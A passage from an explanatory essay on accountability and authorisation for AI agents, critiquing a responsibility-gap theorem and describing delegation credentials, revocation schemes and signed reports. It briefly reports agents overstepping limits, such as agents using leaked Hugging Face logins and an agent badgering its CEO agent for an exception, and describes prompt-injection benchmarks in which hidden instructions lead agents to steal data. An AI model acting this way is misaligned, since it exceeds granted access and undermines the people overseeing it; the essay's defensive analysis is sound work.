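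The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues covers interactions between agents in more detail. For each agent, they want an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. They count it as a governance failure if investigators can identify the agent at fault but not the person who authorised it, for example because several people ran agents through the same account.

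They also let a company measure the missing factor, time. It would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track their approvals per hour and the time each one takes. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo its actions, since otherwise they "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene".

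Much of this assumes that one organisation governs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish that situation from a shared platform with common rules, and from the open internet, where no authority covers everyone. A company can move from governing every agent to the open internet without noticing. If customers start sending their own AI agents to ask for refunds, half of each conversation comes from agents that the company can't inspect or shut down. The head of support can still answer for her own agents, but not for the customers' agents. For policymakers, Reid and colleagues' framework identifies risks that no existing organisation can control. Singapore's framework is more useful to a company deciding what to do with its own agents next month.

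### The named overseer as a moral crumple zone

All this guidance encourages companies to name a responsible person, which helps only if that person has some control. Passi and Singh call people who have none "moral crumple zones", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

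The head of recruitment could end up in the same position. Her employer has named her, trained her and given her the title that Article 26(2) seems to require. If the agents reject every applicant over fifty, she is the person recorded as overseeing them. The duty under the Act belongs to the company, so appointing her doesn't remove it. But the company could still dismiss her and tell the newspapers that human oversight had failed.

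The judges in the Čelebići case endorsed a warning that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for the acts of others when the link of control is "absent or too remote". That principle would give her a good defence. But the executives who chose the arrangement had even less contact with the agents than she did, so the same principle could become the excuse that Bemba's critics and Oliver worry about.

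The solution is to judge people by the decisions they actually controlled. The executives chose to run twenty-one agents with one email a day, and they could have foreseen that nobody would catch a mistake in time, even though they didn't choose which applicants to reject. The *Restatement*'s rule on negligent supervision already works this way for human agents. Written load limits like those in the Australian framework would make it easier to apply. If a reviewer can handle forty decisions an hour and a manager raises the limit to two hundred, there is a record of who made careful review impossible.

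## A theorem on when no single person can be held accountable

Judging people by the decisions they controlled works only if somebody controlled a decision that mattered. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. The usual concepts of responsibility require control and foresight, and the people around a learning machine may have too little of either. Society would then have to give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under those concepts. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) extends the worry to groups of agents. If a harm comes from interactions among many components, no developer or operator may have contributed enough to be culpable.

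In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga tried to formalize this worry. According to their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, once the agents in a loop with people are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four of a set of reasonable-looking rules. They conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot solve the problem unless the agents become less autonomous.

### A graph of influence

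The model is a directed graph of people and AI agents. Unlike in a reporting chain, an arrow runs from one party to another if the first one's output influences the second. In the live-view version of the refund system, three arrows form a loop. The head of support instructs the orchestrator, the orchestrator instructs a sub-agent, and the sub-agent's actions appear on her screen and may lead her to change her instructions.

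Tibebu and Shemtaga score an agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 in four respects: its beliefs, its actions, its goals and its contacts with other agents. The theorem uses only the scores for beliefs and actions. For beliefs, the score is

*α*ᴱ = 1 − I(*B*ₘ; *B*ₕ) / H(*B*ₘ)

H(*B*ₘ) is the total uncertainty about what the agent believes, and I(*B*ₘ; *B*ₕ) is the part of it that a person's own knowledge removes. If what the head of support knows removes a fifth of the uncertainty, *α*ᴱ is 0.8. The score for actions, *α*ˣ, comes from treating the agent's behaviour as a mixture:

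behaviour = (1 − *α*ˣ) × what the person wants + *α*ˣ × what the agent decides for itself

Multiplying an agent's two scores gives the fraction of its behaviour that is both its own choice and based on beliefs others can't see. An agent that scores 0.8 on both has a product of 0.64. The theorem depends on *Λ*, the smallest product among the AI agents in a loop with people.

### Four axioms and a sum that falls short

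For every type of outcome, an accountability framework gives each party *i* a share of responsibility, *ρ*ᵢ. The party may be a person or an AI agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga require four things of the shares:

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | *ρ*ᵢ > 0 only if *i* has a causal effect | Nobody is responsible for what they didn't influence |
| Foreseeability bound | *ρ*ᵢ ≤ *κ*ᵢ | Nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome |
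| Non-vacuity | at least one *ρ*ᵢ ≥ *τ* | Somebody has more than a trivial share |
| Completeness | all *ρ*ᵢ add up to 1 | No responsibility is left over |

Here *κ*ᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what party *i* knows and does, and *τ* is a minimum share that a regulator might choose.

The proof takes an outcome that only the members of a loop can affect, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. It then uses a lemma that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *Λ*, because every member's forecast depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. With *n* members, the shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). This is less than 1, and completeness fails, whenever

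*Λ* > 1 − 1/*n*

where *n* is the size of the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents.

In the loop of three with *Λ* = 0.8, each member's share can be at most 0.2. The shares therefore add up to at most 0.6, leaving at least 40% of the responsibility unassigned. The threshold for *Λ* is about 0.67 for a loop of three, 0.5 for a person and an agent who respond to each other, and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

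Oddly, a longer loop makes the requirement easier to meet. Five shares of 0.2 add up to exactly 1, so the company could meet it by passing everything through two more people who understand the agents no better than the head of support does.

### A mistake in the lemma

The counting is correct, but the limit of 0.2 it uses doesn't hold in general. Suppose there are only two types of outcome: the company pays a wrong refund, or it doesn't. Whatever the head of support knows, her probabilities for the two must add up to 1. If nobody outside the loop affects whether a wrong refund goes out, the lemma covers both outcomes. It then implies that she can give neither more than 0.2, which is impossible.

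The mistake is to infer that people with little information about an outcome must consider it unlikely. Someone who knows nothing about a coin still gives heads a probability of 50%. If the refund agents have made a mistake on 95% of days so far, the head of support can expect one tomorrow with about 95% confidence, even if she understands none of their reasoning. The foreseeability bound would then allow her a share of 0.95.

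The limit of 0.2 can still hold if there are at least five types of outcome and every member of the loop considers each one unlikely. One could also redefine foresight as the fraction of uncertainty a person can remove. But then somebody who knew that her agents nearly always made mistakes, but not which ones, might count as having hardly any foresight.

The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop has one, because an outsider doesn't change how the members respond to each other. But an outsider can change what they respond to, as a director does by setting the refund budget. The vendor that trained the model also influences the result from outside the loop. Attributability doesn't exclude either of them, which matters because the people who set up a system are often the best candidates for responsibility.

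### Structures without loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that a system without mixed loops stays governable at any level of autonomy. In their example, twenty elected officials and their staff review everything that four AI systems produce, and the systems don't respond to the reviews while a decision is being made. Without this feedback, each party's effect is separable from everyone else's in the model. Each party then gets a share proportional to its foresight, *κ*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the *κ*ᵢ.

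These shares respect the foreseeability bound only if the sum is at least 1, which Tibebu and Shemtaga assume. But suppose a builder throws a brick off a roof without looking and has a 10% chance of hitting someone. If the brick hits someone, his share can be at most 0.1, and nobody else can take the other 0.9. The axioms conflict here, even with no loop and no AI, because they cap responsibility at the probability of the harm and also require the shares to add up to 1. For many unlikely harms, both requirements can't be met.

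The model also describes reporting chains poorly. The refund system's reporting graph has no loops, because all its arrows point upwards, but its influence graph has one as soon as the head of support gives an instruction, reads the result and reacts to it. If she gave her instructions once and never checked the results, the loop would disappear and the system would count as governable under the model, though she would have less control.

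"Governable" here means only that someone can assign the shares of responsibility consistently. Most of it could go to the orchestrator, which cannot compensate a customer or be fired.

Tibebu and Shemtaga advise organisations to avoid small loops, for instance by keeping agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same decision. This may be good advice for a different reason, which is that an agent that sees every refusal can keep rephrasing its request. Claudius similarly kept arguing with its CEO agent until it got an exception. But an organisation that removed all feedback would also stop its people from correcting the agents.

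### Three thousand simulated systems

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems of five people and five agents. They drew the autonomy scores at random, varied how many arrows connected the parties, and calculated the responsibility left over. The leftover responsibility was zero for every system below the threshold and positive for every system above it that had a mixed loop.

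The result could hardly have been different, because Tibebu and Shemtaga calculated the leftover as 1 − *n*(1 − *Λ*), which is positive exactly when *Λ* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. The simulated agents took no actions and no simulated person tried to predict any, so the test could not have exposed the mistake in the lemma. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the simulations check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

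The reported results are also hard to reconcile with the description of the simulation. If both scores are uniformly random, an agent's product exceeds 0.5 about 15% of the time. The chance that all five agents exceed 0.5, the minimum any loop requires, is about one in 12,000. In the thousand most densely connected systems, nearly every agent should be in a loop with a person, so probably none of them should be above the threshold. Yet the paper reports an average leftover of 0.28 for those above it.

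The paper's worked examples use made-up scores too. In one, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents, and *Λ* is 0.621, just below the threshold of 0.667. Raising *Λ* to 0.7 leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. To get real scores, Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating *α*ˣ from records of what people approved and rejected. But Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so such a record could make an agent seem to do what people want even though the record only shows that they clicked to approve.

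### Should foresight limit responsibility?

Legal liability often doesn't depend on the foreseeability bound. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a dangerous product even if it took every reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work, whether or not it could have predicted them. Even if these rules only decide who pays, whereas the theorem is about who is truly responsible, the builder's case still counts against the bound. He is to blame for the injury because he knew there was a risk and had no good reason to take it. He had to foresee some risk to be blamed, but a 10% risk doesn't make him only 10% responsible.

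Baum and colleagues reject the bound for a different reason. People delegate to agents so that they don't have to control or foresee every action, so a theory that demands both will produce a gap "by construction". Baum and colleagues instead hold the principal answerable, meaning that those affected can demand an explanation of how she set up and supervised the agent. Suppose a professor's AI secretary exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The professor owes the affected colleague an explanation. If she can show that her precautions were adequate, she has answered for the harm without deserving blame.

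The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the leak was unforeseeable, the professor had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt Maximilian Kiener's reply that she had an earlier one, when she decided what precautions to take against leaks in general. This reply is persuasive when applied to someone who chose to use the agent and could set its limits, but much less so when applied to an employee who inherited twenty agents and couldn't change them.

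In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener proposes that people can also make themselves answerable by taking responsibility, even after the harm has happened. A chief executive could do this for the refund agents, but a customer can't count on anyone volunteering. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap.

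Baum and colleagues' account doesn't cover systems with several agents or several principals, so it doesn't directly answer the theorem. It also establishes only who owes an explanation, not who must pay compensation.

### Do the shares have to add up?

If three companies jointly cause an indivisible loss of €90,000, courts may hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim can then collect the full €90,000 from any one of them, but no more than that in total. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness, because it leaves none of the loss unassigned. But under the same rule, each company can be liable for the whole loss, which their axiom doesn't allow.

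Moral responsibility may work the same way. Suppose two managers independently approve the same wrong payment, and either approval would have been enough. Having two approvers does not halve each manager's responsibility. (If the payment needed both approvals, it is less clear whether each is fully responsible.) Baum and colleagues write that "Responsibility is not a pie", meaning that the provider of an agent and the person using it can both be fully answerable for the same harm. The practical problem of whom to ask first remains.

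Even researchers who divide blame into portions don't always require the portions to add up to a fixed total. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) treats a fixed total as one desirable property among several. Another is that an agent should never get more blame under uncertainty than it would if the facts were known. When the evidence is poor, that rule may leave some blame unassigned to avoid blaming the wrong party.

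Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that accepting a smaller total only moves the threshold, which becomes 1 − *γ*/*n* if the shares need to cover only a fraction *γ*. With *n* = 3 and *Λ* = 0.8, a framework could cover 60% of the responsibility, and they consider the missing 40% a failure of governance. They also find that pooling the group's foresight raises the threshold without removing it. The conflict disappears if the group as a whole can be responsible, as in Ubuntu and Confucian ethics.

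They suggest spreading responsibility over coalitions, perhaps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops such a method for individual agents. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Suppose a loss occurs only if a manager writes a vague policy and an orchestrator leaves out the refund limit. Whoever joins last completes the cause, and each is last in one of the two orders, so each gets half. The shares always add up to the whole because they aren't capped at what each party could foresee.

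Their reply on transparency is less convincing. If logs and explanations let people work out more of what an agent believes, *α*ᴱ falls. With *α*ˣ = 1, lowering *α*ᴱ from 0.8 to 0.6 would bring the loop of three back below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as reducing the agent's autonomy, so by definition transparency cannot help at a fixed level of autonomy. But the agent would be as free to act as before, and its supervisor would know more about it.

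A company that wants to keep both its autonomous agents and a complete set of shares can still name an overseer who has no influence on the outcome. This violates the rules on causation and foresight, and the overseer becomes a moral crumple zone. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why companies are tempted to do something similar. Producing another AI decision takes few resources, while examining it properly takes scarce human attention, so organisations use human review to preserve the appearance of responsibility.

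### Reactions to the theorem and the wider debate

The theorem has drawn little published comment. Blanchette accepts it, reports having derived the same result independently, and applies it to court cases about criminal risk scores, discrimination and medical decisions. Blanchette also proposes systems that refuse to grant authority where nobody can establish who caused what. Such refusals could be a sensible precaution for irreversible actions even if the theorem is wrong.

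Other writers doubt that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces either to the old problem of "many hands", where many people each contribute a little, or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to the technology. Medsker and Virmani warn in *The Accountability Vacuum*, published on AIhub in July 2026, that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it. A theorem in which more autonomy leaves more responsibility unassigned could easily serve as that kind of excuse.

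*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a middle position. Investigators can still locate a fault if each agent's promised behaviour was specified in enough detail beforehand, but a chain of responsibility may have no unique logical end because there may be no single set of axioms to reason from.

### Gaps that come from how a group decides

A different theorem, from Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), uses no probabilities or shares. They call a party responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. In their example, launching American nuclear missiles takes an order from the president and two officers turning their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, since each could have stopped it. But if the missiles aren't launched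 after an enemy attack, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone.

The theorem is that every possible outcome has some individual responsible for it exactly when every course of events includes a point at which one party could have secured either result. For example, a dean who could decide a matter herself but passes it to a committee of three is responsible for whatever the committee decides. The committee members are not individually responsible, because none of them could settle a secret majority vote alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) finds that a party able to decide the result alone is also necessary to avoid the opposite problem, in which several parties share responsibility for the same outcome.

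In this model, voting rules and divided powers can create a gap even without a loop or an autonomous agent, and a company can change those rules and powers. The head of support resembles the dean because she could have decided any refund request herself before giving it to the orchestrator.

When people lack information, Naumov and Tao also require, for someone to be responsible, that they knew how to prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the wrong one of two straws could have drawn the other, but didn't know which was which. The head of support could have found out how by reading the request first. But the model covers one yes-or-no decision at a time, so under it she can be responsible for each of the ten thousand refunds, although at one a minute she could have decided only 480 in an eight-hour day.

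## Credentials that prove who authorised an agent

A company can decide who answers for its agents, but an outside business can't see that decision. When a booking agent orders a train ticket, the railway doesn't know whether a person asked for it or how much the agent may spend. Several recent proposals would have the agent carry credentials so the railway can check both before selling the ticket.

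*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) is an early proposal for letting a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do. Moltbook's ownership record, by comparison, contained nothing about permissions.

All of these proposals rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that a person or program computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

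### Extending the login standards

South and colleagues build on two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, such as allowing an online calendar to read her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect extends OAuth so that a login provider can also confirm who the user is.

In the proposed extension, the user logs in to such a provider, registers her agent there, and signs a delegation token. The agent can then present three tokens to a service:

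| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the user, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent, and optionally its documentation, abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission expires or where to check whether the user has revoked it, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs |

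The references can be hashes, short codes that change if anything in the original document changes. An agent therefore can't combine one person's delegation token with another person's identity.

An agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent reads only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it hasn't used all the available information. An agent-ID token can list only limitations that somebody knows about, but if it had listed this one, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video.

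### What standards bodies have done since

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that it was forming a working group on agent authentication and developing specifications for purchases by agents. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. Neither is a finished FIDO standard. FIDO members will evaluate both and develop them further, according to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

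MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, already have rules for authentication. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, these rules cover identity and broad permissions, whereas many research proposals tie an agent's authority to particular operations.

OAuth also has an extension, Token Exchange, that can record a chain of parties acting for one another. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the extension doesn't require anyone to reduce the permissions at each link.

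### A €500 trip and a €200 ticket

Suppose that a user authorises an orchestrator on Monday morning to spend up to €500 on travel. The orchestrator then authorises a booking agent to buy one train ticket for up to €200. Each link has its own credential:

| | User to orchestrator | Orchestrator to booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Travel | One train ticket |
| Limit | €500 | €200 |
| Expires | Friday at 18:00 | Monday at 10:00 |
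| Further delegation | Allowed once | Not allowed |
| Who can revoke it | The user | The orchestrator, or the user by revoking the first credential |

The booking agent shows both credentials to the railway, which checks the signatures, the expiry times and whether anyone has revoked either credential. The railway also checks that the second credential grants no more authority than the first. If the orchestrator had written €600 in the second credential, the booking agent would still have no right to spend more than €500. This rule is called attenuation: an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds, and normally passes on less.

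Muruaga would leave the calculation to software that the agents can't influence:

sub-agent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions its role needs

If the orchestrator may book trains, flights and hotels, and the booking agent's role covers trains and concerts, the booking agent may book only trains. Prohibitions accumulate, so the booking agent inherits all of the orchestrator's and can't remove any. Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more resources than the agent above it in the chain. The software made the expected decision in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight links.

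The proof covers one chain of delegation at a time, but an orchestrator can start several. If it gives three booking agents €200 each, every credential stays within the €500 limit, but together the agents can spend €600. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two agents that may each buy one item when the user wanted only one. The solution is a shared record of the remaining balance. The software has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, because otherwise two agents could both find the last €200 available and try to spend it.

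The credentials expire without further action from the user. Even if she forgets about the trip, the booking agent loses its authority at ten o'clock and the orchestrator loses its authority on Friday.

Revocation is less predictable. If the user revokes the first credential before the booking agent orders a ticket, the railway should refuse the order. Once the agent has sent the order, only the railway can cancel it, and once the railway has issued the ticket, the user needs a refund. If the connection fails after the agent sends the order but before it receives a reply, nobody on the user's side knows whether the agent bought a ticket. As Zhou and Zhang note, revoking the credential then prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. The money should stay reserved until the railway answers.

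News of a revocation also takes time to spread. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the number of actions an agent can still take in the meantime:

actions per minute × (minutes a service relies on its last check + minutes the news takes to arrive)

If the payment service rechecks credentials every five minutes and a revocation takes another minute to reach it, an agent that issues one refund a minute could issue six more after the company revokes its authority.

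### When two orchestrators share an agent

Suppose that the user also has an orchestrator for business trips, which uses the same booking agent as the holiday orchestrator. The booking agent has authorised a third agent to choose seats:

user → holiday orchestrator → booking agent → seat agent

user → business orchestrator → booking agent → seat agent

The holiday orchestrator now withdraws its authorisation from the booking agent. If the software cancelled everything below that link, it would also stop the business bookings. Liu and colleagues propose a scheme called VERA that stops only the agents with no other valid path from a root, a starting point that the checking party has decided to trust. If *G* is the graph of authorisations and *e* is the withdrawn link, the agents that lose their authority are

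reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents at the end of some path from a root. In this case no agent loses its authority, because the path through the business orchestrator still leads to both the booking agent and the seat agent.

This is almost the same calculation as the connectivity check for the refund agents, which couldn't establish control. Connectivity does establish permission in VERA, because the scheme defines an authorised agent as one with a valid path from a root.

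Software has to check simultaneous withdrawals together. If both orchestrators withdraw at once, the booking agent should lose its authority, but software that checked each withdrawal separately would find the other orchestrator's path intact each time and leave the agent running. In tests on 200 random graphs, checking withdrawals separately left at least one agent wrongly authorised in about 21% of cases. Liu and colleagues sampled only withdrawals that affected agents with several parents, so the problem would be rarer among withdrawals in general.

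They also tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the 25 contained an agent with more than one parent. In 320 tests they withdrew one link to an agent that had another valid path. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all 320, while the alternative rule, which cancels everything below the withdrawn link, removed it every time. Both results follow from how the rules are defined, so they show that the software works, not that VERA's rule is the right one. Of 47 workflow graphs from other people's LangGraph applications, 31 had a component with several parents, which suggests that the choice of rule often matters.

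Companies also need to cancel authority beyond their own systems. If the seat agent belongs to the railway, and the booking agent's company cancels permissions only in its own records, the seat agent may keep running without anyone's authorisation. Cancelling within one company failed in all 880 tests in which the withdrawal should have affected an agent elsewhere. VERA gives outside companies a signed proof. The proof includes an intact path for every agent that keeps its authority and a complete list of incoming links for every agent that loses it, so nobody can hide a path. Checking a proof for 1,000 agents took about a quarter of a second. But VERA relies on other software to deliver these proofs, and a company that hasn't heard about a withdrawal will keep accepting the agent.

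VERA's rule suits a user who has no more holidays to book, but it works poorly if she has found that the booking agent buys the wrong tickets, because the agent will keep buying them for her business trips. To stop it, she would have to revoke the agent's authority entirely, which Liu and colleagues also consider appropriate when someone has stolen an agent's key. The more orchestrators share an agent, the less any one of them can do to stop it. A stricter rule could require every parent's consent, but then one orchestrator could halt work that the others depend on.

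The root of a delegation chain doesn't have to be a person. It could be a company's server that signs authorisations automatically, in which case a valid path back to it wouldn't show that anyone had made a decision. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that every chain should lead back to a human and be recorded in a form that people can interpret. The record has to show what somebody authorised and under what conditions, as well as that delegation took place.

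### Tying permission to a particular purchase

A credential that lets an agent buy one train ticket for up to €200 does not specify which ticket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* narrows the choice with mandates, which are signed authorisations linked to the contents of a purchase. The merchant receives a checkout mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate.

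When the user is present, the railway first signs a checkout that lists the train, the date and the price. Both mandates include a hash of this checkout. The user sees the details on a trusted screen and signs. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen, which makes it harder for an agent to misdescribe the purchase to the user. If anyone later changes the date, the hash no longer matches and the railway must refuse the order.

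If she won't be present for the purchase, she signs open mandates in advance, with conditions such as a budget and lists of acceptable merchants and items. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with its own key, and the railway and the payment companies check them against her conditions. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, and the mandate expires after an hour.

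An agent might try to use an open mandate for two purchases. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a rejection for the first attempt, but the rule is addressed to the shopping agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. It would be safer if payment companies also kept their own record of used mandates.

The current version of AP2 also does not cover delegation between agents, so it has no standard way to express the orchestrator's €200 authorisation. Instead, the user herself could sign a mandate for the booking agent, or the orchestrator could buy the ticket.

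### Looking up authority just before the payment

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority Protocol, which treats a credential as evidence that somebody granted authority in the past. The protocol also checks whether the grant still holds, because a mandate that was correct an hour ago may be out of date. Blackburn and colleagues are executives at ChainIT, which developed the protocol.

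The agent can propose a payment, but it has no direct access to the bank account. Other software then goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the organisation's current record of who may authorise what.
2. It checks evidence about the payment, such as whether the payee is under sanctions. Each piece of evidence has a maximum age.
3. It reserves the amount from the agent's remaining limit.
4. If the payment is outside the agent's limits, it asks people with the necessary authority to approve that exact payment.
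5. It issues a single-use credential that expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The payment system compares the credential with the actual instruction, uses it up, and sends the money.

In Blackburn and colleagues' example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a $3,800 invoice without involving anyone. Later it proposes two simultaneous payments of $4,000 when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains. The software reserves the money for one and rejects the other. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs approval from both the director and a colleague, and the agent's limits stay the same afterwards.

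On the trip, this would prevent three booking agents from spending €600. When one finds a ticket for €184, the software reserves that amount, leaving the others at most €316 between them. But Jane's agent is not allowed to delegate to other agents, so the user would have to permit that explicitly.

The Authority Protocol is a design, and Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of how well it works. They say it can't prevent somebody from deceiving Jane about what an invoice is for, Jane and her colleague from conspiring, or an attacker from taking over an agent that still has its key.

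### Harm that valid permissions allow

Sometimes the credential is broader than what the user agreed to. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential for "sending mail". The mail service can validate that credential and still let the agent send any document to anyone. The same thing would happen if "one train ticket for up to €200" became permission to charge the user's card.

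Translating a person's instructions into precise rules can leave gaps. South and colleagues suggest that a language model write the rules and the user review them. In their example, the user allows access to a project's files but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule blocking a folder called "financials2023". The agent could still open a folder called "financials2024" unless the rules block everything they don't mention. The user might notice this, but South and colleagues warn of approval fatigue.

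Other harmful actions fit even a precise credential. A booking agent that buys a €190 ticket for the wrong day has stayed within its limits if nobody included the date. Muruaga's tests show how much harm can remain. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Muruaga assumed that the agent obeyed, so without protection every attack succeeded:

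| Type of attack | Cases | Succeeded with all restrictions | Succeeded with one restriction missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | 544 | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm | 510 | 60.4% | 82.0% |

Direct harm was harder to prevent because a single permitted action can cause it. To stop it, the software would have to examine the details of the action, such as who receives a payment, and Muruaga leaves that to other tools.

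Stealing data takes at least two actions. An agent may need to read confidential documents for one part of its task and send emails for another. Each permission may be harmless alone, but together they let the agent email the documents to a stranger. Muruaga's software therefore keeps a history of each session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. This depends heavily on a complete list of those combinations, and the table shows that removing one pair let almost 40% of the thefts through. Muruaga wrote restrictions for each set of tests, but a company may not know in advance which combinations to forbid. An attacker can also read a document in one session and send it in the next, because the history doesn't carry over.

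Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with more realistic office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga inserted a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and none stole data. In 14 of the 18, the software couldn't distinguish the harmful action from the task because both were the same general type of action, such as creating a calendar event.

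The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the agent's success rate on the user's task fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

### Which conditions of control a credential meets

Of the four conditions of effective control, credentials most improve the ability to change or stop an agent's behaviour. The railway will refuse a €201 ticket whatever the booking agent's reasons for ordering it, and revoking a credential doesn't require the orchestrator to pass on a message. If a credential works only with an agent's secret key, other agents can't use a copy of it. This protection would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. It wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into a server by a route where nobody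 checks credentials.

Credentials also meet the condition of time for limits that the user sets beforehand, because the check happens before the action. The user can be asleep when the railway refuses the ticket. For problems she didn't foresee, quick revocation helps her stop the agent faster once she notices something is wrong, but it doesn't help her notice sooner.

Credentials help less with observing what an agent does. The delegation token can include an address for logs, AP2 provides signed receipts, and the Authority Protocol keeps a permanent record of each payment. These records are useful in a dispute, but they can prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time. A receipt also doesn't explain why an agent chose the wrong ticket, though signed monitoring reports might partly explain it.

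A list of permissions also shows the user the most that the agent may do through services that check the list, but not how the agent tends to fail. The agent-ID token may include known limitations, but it is read mainly by the service that the agent contacts, not by the person who has to supervise the agent.

A user can also sign an authorisation without understanding it. In the daily-summary version of the refund system, the head of support could sign a credential for the orchestrator, which could then issue valid credentials to its twenty sub-agents. If the orchestrator told them that customers have ninety days, instead of thirty, to return goods, every wrong refund could still go through with a valid chain of authority leading back to her. Writing the thirty-day limit into the credentials would prevent this, as long as the payment software can check when each customer bought the goods.

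## Signed reports and rules for relayed approvals

Credentials determine what an agent may do before it acts. Once work is under way, reports travel up the chain to a person and her approvals travel back down, and any agent in between can distort them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind released in February, deals mainly with the reports. It is an untested design for markets in which agents from different companies hire one another. Like the credential schemes, it includes attenuation, but it also gives an agent a way to vouch for work that its client can't watch.

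### What a signature on a report proves

Suppose the refund company's orchestrator, A, is checking whether customers have returned their goods. It asks a delivery firm's agent, B, which passes the job to C, an agent at the warehouse where the parcels arrive. C photographs the contents of 200 parcels and records whether each holds the right item. A has no contract with C, so it has no right to watch C work. The delivery firm may also want to keep its suppliers secret, and the photographs show customers' addresses.

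In such cases, Tomašev and colleagues have B monitor C and summarise C's performance in a report. B might report that C completed the sub-task with a quality score of 0.87, and include how much computing power it used. B signs the report and sends it to A. The signed report is an attestation, a signed statement by one party about what another did or is.

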